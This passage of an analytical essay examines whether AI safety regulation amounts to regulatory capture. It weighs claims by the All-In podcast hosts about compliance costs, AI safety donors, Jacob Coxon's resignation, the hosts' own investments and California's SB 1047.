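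2. The rule affects the large labs' smaller rivals, either directly or through the models they build on.
3. The cost is high enough to make rivals close, stay out of the market or raise their prices.
4. The large labs gain more from weaker competition than they spend on the rule.
5. Therefore, these rules protect incumbents.

Plans, audits and legal advice have largely fixed costs, but some other duties don't. Required testing may delay a model's release, and a delay costs more when the company sells more. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites. Losing 1% of one month's sales to a delay would cost the company about $54 million, far more than the $2 million in the example. A start-up with a single product might still suffer more, because it would have nothing else to sell while it waited.

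Whether a rule affects smaller rivals depends on its text, which the hosts often overlook because they talk about regulation in general. In the May 2025 episode, Sacks said that Biden's executive order had aimed to "anoint two or three winners". He cited the administration's policies and what he saw as left-wing bias in the models as evidence. But bias in a model's answers is not evidence about who may compete with its maker. The order could not block a release, and its threshold was too high to cover most companies' models.

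The cost of compliance is unlikely to deter a company that wants to compete at the frontier, because anyone who can raise the $100 million or more that GPT-4 cost to train can find another $2 million to comply. The price of computing power already keeps most companies out, and Amodei acknowledged in his August post that AI tends to concentrate economic power for this reason. Kahn compares AI with the restaurant trade, where large chains probably find it easier to follow the rules, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This shows that competition can survive regulation, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. The cost of compliance is a more serious threat to start-ups that adapt existing models, if the rule applies to them.

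The labs can profit only if customers who lose a small supplier turn to them and pay more. Sacks also argued in August 2026 that an AI regulator would handicap the United States against China, because China would not adopt the same constraints. But if American customers could switch to cheap Chinese models, the American labs could not raise their prices, and the rule would cost them money without protecting them. Sacks can be right about both incumbents and China only if something keeps Chinese models out of the American market, such as a ban or customer distrust.

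The conclusion is therefore true of only some safety rules. A licence with a low cut-off would probably protect the large labs, and so would duties on everyone who modifies an open-weight model. A duty to report safety tests probably would not if it applied only to the most expensive models.

### When protection counts as capture

A rule can protect incumbents without being a case of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture far too readily, often because the story is plausible. Under their stricter definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation must repeatedly or consistently depart from the public interest and serve the industry instead, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest was and show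 that the industry meant to change the policy and succeeded.

The hardest part of showing capture in AI is establishing what the public interest is. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket, a publication of the Stigler Center in Chicago, looking for it in the laws Congress has passed. But Congress had passed no general law on AI safety when the hosts made their accusation in 2023. Without such a law, what the public interest requires depends on how dangerous AI is, so anyone trying to settle the charge of capture has to take a view on the risk.

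Evidence of intent is also easy to overinterpret. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, even though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have often cited the letter as proof that the railways had captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. Similarly, Altman's testimony is evidence of what he asked for, not of what an agency would have done.

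Olney's advice also shows that companies may prefer a weak regulator to a strict one. The definition of capture also covers an industry that talks lawmakers out of a rule the public needs, though the hosts look for capture in rules that are too strict.

Unequal costs do not prove capture either. The economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that workplace safety and pollution rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in the South, and concluded that regulation had become a "predatory device". Carpenter and Moss think that conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Yandle's work suggests a more innocent explanation, which is that regulators like simple, uniform rules because they are easy to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. Such rules can cost small companies more even if no large company asked for them.

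The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to limits on cotton dust in mills once they had paid to comply. He inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, accept that this is possible, but caution that a rule may also survive because laws are hard to change or because the public supports it. They add that the interests of the public and the industry sometimes coincide. The same caution applies when an AI lab backs a law that requires what it already does.

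By this standard, the hosts had reasonable grounds for suspicion in 2023 but no proof. Altman had asked for a licence that could have kept rivals out, but none existed, so there was no policy to examine for signs of capture. The labs' lobbying on later bills is better evidence of what they wanted.

Carpenter treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong, and Moss and Carpenter reject the old assumption that powerful companies always get the barriers to entry they want. This affects the remedy, because people who allege capture often want to abolish the rule or the agency when a smaller change might be enough. For example, if the problem with an AI bill is that it covers start-ups that modify open-weight models, lawmakers can exempt those start-ups.

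### A true warning can also be profitable

These economic arguments can't show whether the warnings about AI are correct. A lab may profit from a true warning, just as a smoke alarm company profits from a justified fear of fire. Scientists may also be wrong about the risks even if they have nothing to sell.

The hosts themselves have said that the dangers are real. In the May 2025 episode, Sacks said there was "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control, and that he thought about it all the time. He accepted that someone might one day use AI to make a biological weapon, and later added, "I'm not cavalier about these risks." Calacanis said at the start that people were "rightfully" concerned about AI's effects. Palihapitiya was more dismissive. He called the models of the time "an exceptionally good autocomplete" and thought people should worry more about overregulation,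 though he accepted that the models might improve enough to become artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Sacks also accepted that the people issuing the warnings were sincere. Palihapitiya had said that Anthropic's safety warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising, and asked whether people believed in the danger only when they were raising money. "I think they believe it all the time," Sacks replied, though he thought the press releases might be timed to fundraising. The coincidence is weak evidence of such timing, because Anthropic raises money so often that any warning will usually be close to a funding round. Amodei's warning about job losses, which had prompted the discussion, came about three months after one round and three months before the next.

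Sacks granted that the risk existed but gave other reasons to oppose the rules. He put the chance that China would win the AI race at perhaps 30% and the chance of losing control of AI much lower, and argued that rules aimed only at preventing loss of control could make a Chinese win more likely. Friedberg disagreed with part of this, calling the race between nations a "false narrative". Comparing the two chances also leaves out how bad each outcome would be. A small chance of human extinction may deserve more attention than a larger chance of losing a technological race.

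Sacks added that none of Biden's rules would have prevented the worst outcomes, and said he would be "all ears" once someone worked out how to prevent them. These objections are stronger than the accusation about motives, because they would apply even if every lab were selfless. But he was asking a lot of a first set of rules. A duty to report test results can't stop a superintelligence, but it could alert a government to a dangerous model in time to act.

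Motives still matter when outsiders can't check what a lab says. People are right to give less weight to a frightening result from a lab's private test if the lab would profit from being believed. Sacks gave an example in the same episode. As he remembered it, Anthropic had presented a sample of its model's output that could supposedly help a bioterrorist, which caught the interest of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and led to the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Sacks said the output had since been discredited but did not say by whom, so his listeners also had to rely on his word.

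Distrust of a lab is a reason to give its claims less weight, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. Distrust is also a reason to let independent experts test the lab's models, since the public would then depend less on the lab's word. Sacks complains that testing would delay new models, which is a fair objection to an agency that can hold up a release, but not to one that only tests models and publishes the results.

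## Who pays for AI safety advocacy, and what did the hosts themselves stand to gain?

By May 2023, Sacks was accusing AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. His accusation against the donors behind AI safety groups came later. The first full version that can be confidently dated is from an All-In episode in late May 2025, when he was already working in the White House. An obvious opportunity to make it had come eighteen months earlier, when OpenAI's board, which included two people with ties to effective altruism, fired Sam Altman.

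### The OpenAI board crisis

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a company, and its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By the following Monday more than 95% of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman soon returned. Two of the three independent directors on the six-member board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

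Some people immediately blamed the effective altruism movement. In *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla attacked the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. His firm was an early investor in OpenAI, so he had money at stake. A more measured commentary in Fortune (2023) also pointed to Toner's and McCauley's ties to the movement and called effective altruists some of the loudest advocates of guardrails on AI.

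A few days after the dismissal, Sacks discussed the crisis on Calacanis's other podcast, This Week in Startups, in the episode *OpenAI Chaos Continues with Sunny Madra and David Sacks* (2023). The published outline covers how the board handled the dismissal, Altman's unusual financial incentives and the standard way to structure a start-up. The show's list of key points adds the plight of employees whose visas depended on their jobs. Neither includes effective altruism. Sacks may well have mentioned it during an hour of conversation, but the main complaint was about bad governance.

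The OpenAI board crisis complicates the view that effective altruists and the labs share a single interest. Altman had asked the Senate for an AI licensing agency that May, and directors with ties to the movement later voted to remove him. Their reasons are unclear. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran the company after the vote, said the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety.

Sacks mainly blamed companies in 2023, and the donors became central only in 2025. Because the title of the 2025 episode includes "EA Cult Returns", the hosts may have mocked the movement before, but jokes about a cult would fall well short of the argument Sacks made in May 2025. "Returns" could also refer to the movement's recovery from the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him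 of fraud.

### The donor thesis in 2025

Calacanis introduced the subject with a chart of AI safety groups from an article by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. He said donors had put $1.6 billion into organisations that set out to "scare the bejesus out of everybody". He called this astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement.

In the All-In Podcast episode, Sacks then traced the connections. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, financed Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Sacks said funded essentially all the other groups. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found it, was married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister. Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on AI in the Biden administration, had since joined Anthropic. Sacks concluded that the movement, the administration and the company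 formed "a very tightly wound network", and that its goal was worldwide regulation of computing power.

The family tie is real, but Sacks spoke as if Karnofsky still handed out the grants, although Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic early in 2025. Chhabra and Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving government. Officials who hope for a job may favour a likely employer, so it's fair to worry about anyone who moves between government and industry, but Chhabra and Kelly's later jobs don't show that Anthropic influenced the earlier policy.

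Sacks's evidence for a common agenda was weaker. He listed results from a quick search for "global compute governance", including controls on access to AI chips and international agreements, and observed that Biden had pursued similar policies. But people can want the same policy for different reasons. Many Republicans in Congress with no connection to effective altruism also supported keeping advanced chips from China. Sacks anticipated this sort of objection by saying the movement was rebranding itself as hawkish on China to win over Trump's officials. Some advocates may have done so, but that can't explain the politicians who were already hawkish.

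He openly said he raised the subject for political reasons, because he wanted Republicans to learn where the ideology came from and who paid for it. He said he became aware of Moskovitz's politics during the campaign to recall Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's progressive district attorney, whom Moskovitz had supported. He called the donors "Trump haters" who needed to be "loomered", a reference to Laura Loomer, an activist who campaigns to have officials dismissed for disloyalty to Trump. His grudge helps explain why he treated support for a local prosecutor as relevant to AI policy, though it doesn't make his facts wrong.

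Palihapitiya and Friedberg offered different explanations. Palihapitiya pointed out that Anthropic's employees could sell some of their shares when the company raised money. So people were growing rich while holding a particular view of AI, and he expected the money to strengthen that view. Friedberg thought that any major social change leaves a vacuum, which people rush to fill by claiming to be wiser than everyone else. "Fear is a great way of getting into power," he said. On his account, fear would attract people who wanted power even if no philanthropist had funded AI safety advocacy.

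Sacks gave the thesis its best-known name in November 2025, when he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks again relied on Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, mainly Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried had been in prison for more than two years by then, so he was not financing a campaign in 2025, whatever he had funded before.

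Sacks now claimed that this "propaganda money" had changed public opinion. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But in the same survey, the figure was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. American donors' spending would not explain why the Dutch, who were not its main audience, were slightly more suspicious than Americans. The gap more likely reflects a difference between rich Western countries and fast-growing Asian ones, since respondents in Indonesia and Thailand were also very optimistic.

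Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential as well as "unprecedented risks", and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on them. This doesn't answer the complaint about concentrated funding. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a better reply when he said that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, whereas the billionaires mostly talk about extinction. If the donors had bought public opinion, the public would probably repeat their message.

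### What the grant records show

Grant records support the claim that a few people pay for much of this work. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has published grants of about $9 million in 2022 and 2023 to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. Bankman-Fried's foundation had given the same group $6.5 million before FTX collapsed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University where Toner worked while she sat on OpenAI's board.

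Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Sacks could have cited this grant in 2023 as evidence that effective altruists helped fund a lab at an early stage. The grant also shows that funding a lab can bring little control over it. OpenAI set up its profit-making arm in 2019, and by the end of 2023 the directors with ties to the movement had lost their fight with Altman.

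The Future of Life Institute published the letter calling for a six-month pause. Elon Musk, a friend and business associate of Sacks, gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars in 2021. Open Philanthropy has given it comparatively little. The pause letter and the extinction statement therefore came from organisations with largely different donors.

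In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in federal agencies, on congressional committees and in senators' offices. Open Philanthropy had helped to launch the nonprofit with about $3 million. Congress lacks technical staff, so a free expert is valuable, and a donor who funds one gains at least some influence over what lawmakers hear. To show that the donor wrote policy, a critic would have to show that a fellow was responsible for a specific clause and that the clause reflected what the donor wanted.

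That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a similar programme at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Anyone suspicious of Horizon's fellows should be suspicious of these too. Under the capture thesis they are arguably more troubling than Horizon's, because their funders were the companies that Congress was thinking of regulating.

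Weiss-Blatt's total includes money for technical research on making models reliable, which has little to do with lobbying. Her map shows hundreds of entities, including university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. She calls the result an "inflated ecosystem" and "a top down" movement. Adelstein told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister".

Both descriptions are partly right. A donor can shape a field without giving orders, by choosing to support people who already agree with him. Those people then write reports, cite one another and testify, and a senator may take them for a dozen independent voices when one foundation's money has kept most of them running. This can happen without a plot and without anyone being insincere. A listener should therefore give less weight to the number of organisations that agree, and more to experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, who did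 not depend on the donors for a living.

Sacks is right that some donors have also invested in a lab. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the next round in 2022, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators later sold the stake for about $1.3 billion. In a September 2026 Townhall column, the commentator Erick Erickson wrongly stated that Moskovitz had led the first round. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's chatbot Claude had written nearly all of the column, so the mistake may have come from Claude.

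Erickson also writes in the column that the people who "own Anthropic" are paying for the movement to regulate it. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early shareholders, but Amazon and Google have since invested billions of dollars each. The early stakes would still be worth a lot, and their owners would gain if regulation protected Anthropic from competition. Press reports in 2025 said that Moskovitz had moved a large part of his stake, then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle. If so, a rise in Anthropic's value would mostly increase his charitable budget. That reduces his personal gain but not his foundation's interest in the company's success.

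The donors seem to have worried about AI before they invested in a company whose founders shared that worry, which counts against profit as their original motive. Tallinn helped found a Cambridge University centre on existential risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Open Philanthropy began making grants on AI risk in 2015. Anthropic was founded in 2021. Tallinn also signed the pause letter, which seems to go against his financial interest as a shareholder.

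### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The dispute over Jacob Coxon in September 2026 tested the donor thesis more strictly, because Sacks and others made specific claims about who did what and when. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked on the early training of models at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September he wrote on X that he had resigned and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 170 million views.

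According to Amuse on X, a newsletter that supports Sacks, he argued on the podcast that somebody must have briefed The Wall Street Journal in advance, because it published its exclusive at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, eighteen minutes before Coxon posted. Sacks also objected that Coxon had disclosed nothing. When WIRED asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he had answered, "No, not yet." His warning was a forecast about what competition might push a lab to do.

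The early story proves preparation, as Sacks says, but it doesn't show who made the arrangements. People often brief a newspaper before an announcement, as companies do before a product launch. Sacks's second point is correct but less damaging than it sounds, because Coxon did not claim to have leaked secrets. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejected the label of whistleblower. He said he was repeating in public what researchers discuss in private.

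The investigator Parker Thayer examined who spread the message, and *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026) relayed his findings two days later. By Thayer's count, the first three people to share the posts with comments, all within fifteen minutes, were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had helped shape AI legislation in California; Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. A member of Coefficient Giving's AI safety staff was fourteenth, after about 27 minutes.

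The financial claim concerns the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives much of his money. Amuse on X, citing the fund's published list for 2025, reports that the fund recommended $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. The third grant cited, $1.635 million, was for the AI Policy Institute, whose name differs from that of Wildeford's organisation, so that figure alone doesn't show that the fund paid his employer. The shared funding of the other two is well documented.

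The speed of the response doesn't show whether anyone coordinated it. Three people who follow AI safety for a living could all have noticed a startling post about it within 15 minutes, especially when a newspaper had just published the story, or they could have known it was coming. At least some of them probably did know, because Coxon said he decided to leave by himself and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. According to Hindustan Times, those people quickly amplified what he said.

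More direct evidence came from Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, whose investigation Asianet Newsable summarises in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Pirate Wires said it had spoken to two people familiar with the matter and seen an email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September. The firm's past clients include Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn that AI could cause human extinction. Yet Coxon had answered "Not at all" when the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign.

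If the report is accurate, that answer was misleading, and Sacks was right to suspect that professionals had helped with the publicity. Coxon might have meant that nobody had helped him decide to resign, but Baier had asked about the campaign. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires. The report did not establish that a donor paid for the help or that Anthropic knew of it, and it did not dispute what Coxon had said about the danger.

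Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave in this way. The evidence for this is that Coxon stayed for only a few months, had once held a fellowship at a London centre for politics and technology, and had received a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 from a programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) similarly described Coxon as a long-standing doomer who chose his moment with the help of an organised network, though he thought Coxon's fear seemed "heartfelt".

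Coxon's career fits poorly with a planned infiltration. He joined OpenAI in 2023, three years before his announcement, and worked on making models more capable. He carried on even after a friend tried to persuade him to stop because the work might endanger the world. A former colleague, Will DePue, remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. Coxon had been reading about the dangers of superintelligence since school, so Goertzel is right that the worry was old, but many people at the labs have read the same books. Even Amuse on X calls the charge an allegation and says the fellowship and scholarship "fit either story".

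Erickson's column also reports that 76% of the 3,500 accounts Thayer sampled among those reposting Coxon were outside the United States. Most of X's users are too, so the figure is weak evidence of foreign interference.

The newsletter also concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. To prove that he did, a critic would need something like an email from the fund to its grantees, a grant that depended on promoting Coxon, or proof that a donor had hired the communications firm for Coxon. Coxon could have answered some of these questions on All-In, where Sacks was ready to ask them, but cancelled on the morning of the interview.

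The idea that Anthropic benefited is even harder to support. The company was preparing to go public, and according to Erickson's column it planned to list a backlash against AI among the risks to investors. Having a former employee tell more than a hundred million people that the company may kill them does not obviously help it sell shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, did say he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and he used the event to call for slower development and outside evaluators. But he could have done that whether or not anybody had planned the event.

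Sacks had a stronger case against those evaluators. Amodei had named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as the kind of group that should have desks inside the labs. Sacks wrote that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, is one documented link. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but personal ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Some exchange of staff is hard to avoid because few people outside the labs know how to test a frontier model. A law could require evaluators to disclose their ties and keep recent employees from working on their old company's models.

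### The hosts' own investments

Sacks mapped his opponents' marriages, jobs and investments, and the All-In hosts have similar ties. Palihapitiya had a stake in Yammer, Calacanis advised Musk about Twitter, and Sacks and Musk both worked at PayPal. All four hosts own a media business together, and one of them went to work for a president whom Musk had helped to elect. A reader could look for conflicts of interest in these ties, but they don't show that the hosts coordinate their opinions, which they plainly didn't do on AI.

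Fortune (2024) reported that Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks co-founded, had invested an undisclosed sum in Musk's AI company xAI. The firm had also backed Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In November 2024 Sacks told All-In's listeners that OpenAI had "gone from nonprofit philanthropy to piranha for-profit company". Musk was suing OpenAI over much the same complaint, and Sacks's firm stood to gain if xAI took customers from its larger rival. His criticism may be fair, but he had a direct financial interest in the subject, of the kind he finds significant in Tallinn's case.

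The stake in xAI doesn't clearly predict Sacks's views on regulation, however. xAI trained models large enough to fall under safety rules, but it had the money to comply. A rule that slowed OpenAI while xAI caught up might have suited xAI's investors. The rest of Craft's portfolio explains his position better. The firm mostly buys stakes in young software companies, which want cheap models to build on and would dislike the regulator for all software that Sacks predicted in 2023.

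Sacks had his own business of this kind. In May 2024 he and Evan Owen launched Glue, a workplace chat service in which employees can bring an AI assistant into a conversation. Glue does not train frontier models, so a reporting duty on the largest developers would have posed little threat to it. But it could have lost a good deal from any rule that made those developers' models more expensive, delayed their release or made them legally risky to build on.

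Palihapitiya's largest known interest in AI was Groq, which made chips for running trained models. His firm Social Capital provided Groq's first funding, about $10 million, in 2017, and in December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology in a deal reportedly worth about $20 billion. Groq sold access to open-weight models running on its chips, so limits on releasing such models would have hurt its business. Palihapitiya also started 8090, a company that uses AI to write business software. His 2023 call for an FDA for AI went against his apparent financial interest, which shows that people's investments don't always predict their opinions.

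Calacanis runs Launch, an investment firm that puts small sums into many new companies. By the mid-2020s, a great many of these used AI. His gain from light regulation would be real but spread across many small investments. Of the four hosts, he pressed the others hardest about job losses in the May 2025 episode.

Nobody has shown that the hosts adopted their views to protect their money. Investors who take the perspective of small companies may sincerely believe that regulation severely harms those companies, just as people who have worried about AI for years may be sincere when they invest in the lab that seems most careful. In both cases, the financial interest is only a reason to check the claim.

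### The ethics waivers and the New York Times

When Sacks took public office, he became subject to a federal criminal statute that forbids officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances. The government can waive the ban if an official's financial interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect their integrity. Sacks, who served part-time as a special government employee and kept his position at Craft, received a waiver for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI a few months later. According to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of his assets in both fields.

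On 30 November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation of Sacks's remaining investments. Its reporters counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The disclosures classified 438 of these as software or hardware companies, although the companies promoted themselves as AI businesses. The public filings did not show what the remaining stakes were worth. The reporters also found that All-In had asked sponsors for $1 million each in connection with the July 2025 event in Washington where Trump presented his AI plan.

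Sacks replied on X that five reporters had spent five months on the story and that his side had rebutted their accusations one by one. He called the result a "nothing burger". His lawyers sent the newspaper a letter of complaint. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for special government employees, that government ethics officials had decided which kinds of AI company he needed to sell, and that public service had cost him money.

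His co-hosts took his side in the episode of 6 December, arguing that such articles discourage talented people from entering government, according to StationLM's summary, *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times, New Poverty Line?* (2025). Scrutiny may have that effect, but this doesn't address whether Sacks had a conflict of interest. Industry insiders, however, were divided on whether his arrangement was savvy or dangerous, according to *OF COURSE, Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Has ALSO Invested In AI*, from the venture capital podcast Newcomer.

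The figure of 449 needs the same caution as Weiss-Blatt's billion. Almost every software company claimed to use AI by late 2025, so the count is weak evidence of how much Sacks would gain from any one decision. A small stake in a payroll software company that has added a chatbot, for example, would give him little reason to change national policy. But Sacks can't easily make this defence, because he predicted in 2023 that an AI regulator would end up governing all software. If that is right, federal policy on AI affects most of the companies on his list.

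Sacks's sale of his largest AI holdings counts in his favour, and the Times did not show that he had chosen a policy to enrich himself. He is entitled to the same benefit of the doubt about his motives that Tallinn gets on the charge of directing Coxon's supporters. But Sacks was helping to make the decisions, while Tallinn is a private citizen who can try to persuade officials. Conflict-of-interest laws apply to officials without proof of bad intent because intent is so hard to prove. When an official receives a waiver instead of selling a holding, the public has to trust the White House's judgement.

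### Political spending on both sides

The AI industry has committed large sums to elections, which complicates Sacks's picture of a rich movement facing an unprepared industry. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of a new super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group favours a single national framework for AI and opposes what it regards as a patchwork of burdensome state laws. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Meta had separately committed about $65 million to state elections by February 2026.

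On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that February to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group hoped to raise at least $50 million in all. The sums announced for the two industry efforts by that month totalled about $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's gift and nearly four times the group's target.

These sums can't be compared directly with the billion dollars on Weiss-Blatt's map. The donors she lists gave their money over roughly a decade, and part of it went to scientists. American charities may not campaign for or against candidates, whereas the industry groups raised their money within months and could spend it directly on elections. Philanthropists probably did outspend companies for years on research and advocacy about catastrophic risk, which few companies had any reason to fund. Once states began to pass laws, the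 companies and their investors caught up quickly.

Anthropic's $20 million is the best evidence here for Sacks's suspicion that a lab is paying for regulation. But the larger sums came from Meta, OpenAI's president and investors with stakes in many AI companies, and they went to the side that wanted fewer state rules. The sides therefore don't divide into donors and industry, or into incumbents and newcomers.

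## What did the hosts say against California's SB 1047, and were they right about the bill?

California's SB 1047, which the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the most fiercely disputed of the early state bills. It would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. In 2023 the hosts had argued about a licence that Altman had only suggested and an executive order that left many details for later. SB 1047 was a detailed draft law, so anyone can check what they said about it. But LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions between 7 February and 3 September, and an objection could be fair to one version and wrong about the next.

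The hosts discussed the bill with Altman on 10 May 2024, while it was still in the state Senate. They returned to it with another guest on 20 December, nearly three months after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### The bill in the spring

The bill's main duties applied to developers of "covered models". The 16 April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. It also covered models that used less computing power but were likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. The draft set no minimum training cost. Developers need less computing power each year to reach the same performance, so a start-up could eventually have matched the best models of 2024 cheaply and come under the bill.

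Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, follow guidance from a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties or cause $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer could avoid most of these duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out such capabilities.

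The developer also had to be able to shut the model down, including "all copies and derivative models". A company can do that on its own servers, but not on the computers of other people who have downloaded the model. The draft did not make clear whose computers this requirement covered.

SB 1047 did not require developers to get the state's permission to train or release a model. A developer that claimed the exemption after testing a finished model could submit its certificate up to 30 days after release, and other developers had to certify their compliance once a year. The attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules.

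### The interview with Altman

A year after Sacks accused Altman of seeking regulatory capture, the hosts interviewed Altman in All-In Podcast's *In conversation with Sam Altman*. The automatic transcript doesn't name the speakers, but Calacanis, the moderator, probably asked what it means to regulate AI and invited Altman to comment on California's proposals. Altman said that most of the ones he had seen concerned him, and that he disliked the idea of every state making its own rules. He preferred an international agency that would check only the most powerful systems, once they could cause "significant global harm".

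The host, probably Calacanis again, then raised the charge of regulatory capture with Altman. He said that OpenAI had the resources to lobby politicians, while start-ups could not cope with the resulting rules, and he credited the argument to Bill Gurley's talk. Altman replied that he would be fine with a rule that applied only to models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion, which he thought would not burden start-ups.

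That is a good answer as far as start-ups are concerned, but a threshold that high would probably have exempted OpenAI's own models too. Altman had said only that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and $10 billion is a hundred times that sum. (The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the $10 billion was the price of the machines, not of one training run.) A rule that applied to nobody yet could not have shut out OpenAI's rivals in 2024, but it could have postponed regulation of OpenAI. His answer therefore doesn't show that he was thinking only of start-ups.

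One of the hosts then objected that governments were giving themselves the right to audit code and trade secrets. He said that California's bill and some federal proposals would have the federal government review a model's parameters, and "then you need their checkmark in order to deploy it". He also predicted that none of the rules would make sense in 12 months. The speaker was probably Friedberg. Palihapitiya had just been about to ask a question, but Friedberg had complained in November 2023 about officials auditing private servers, and the 12-month prediction resembles his earlier remark about medieval literature.

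This description of SB 1047 was wrong. The bill gave powers to California, not the federal government, and under the April draft developers would have arranged their own audits. Neither that draft nor the 5 June one required official approval for a release, so the 30 April version, which was current on the day of the interview, almost certainly didn't either. The speaker may have been thinking of other proposals, such as the federal licensing body that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for in 2023. He had a better point about the state's influence over training, because developers would have had to follow the Frontier Model Division's guidance.

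Altman didn't correct him. He agreed that there were "a lot of crazy proposals out there" and said he had pushed for an agency because detailed laws would be out of date within a year. He gave the safety tests required to certify an aircraft as an example of good regulation. The host liked the comparison because such tests look at what an AI model produces rather than its code, and he asked how to introduce them.

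But an airline can't carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft, so Altman's example involves the same kind of prior approval that the host had just condemned. SB 1047 was milder than aircraft certification. It also relied on testing what a model could do, although the developer would run the tests.

Altman added that he wasn't worried about models at the level of GPT-4 causing a catastrophe. The bill's supporters largely agreed, which is why they had set the threshold above that level. After he left the call, the hosts discussed OpenAI's business, mobile devices and the prospects for scientific discovery, but not the bill.

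### Changes over the summer

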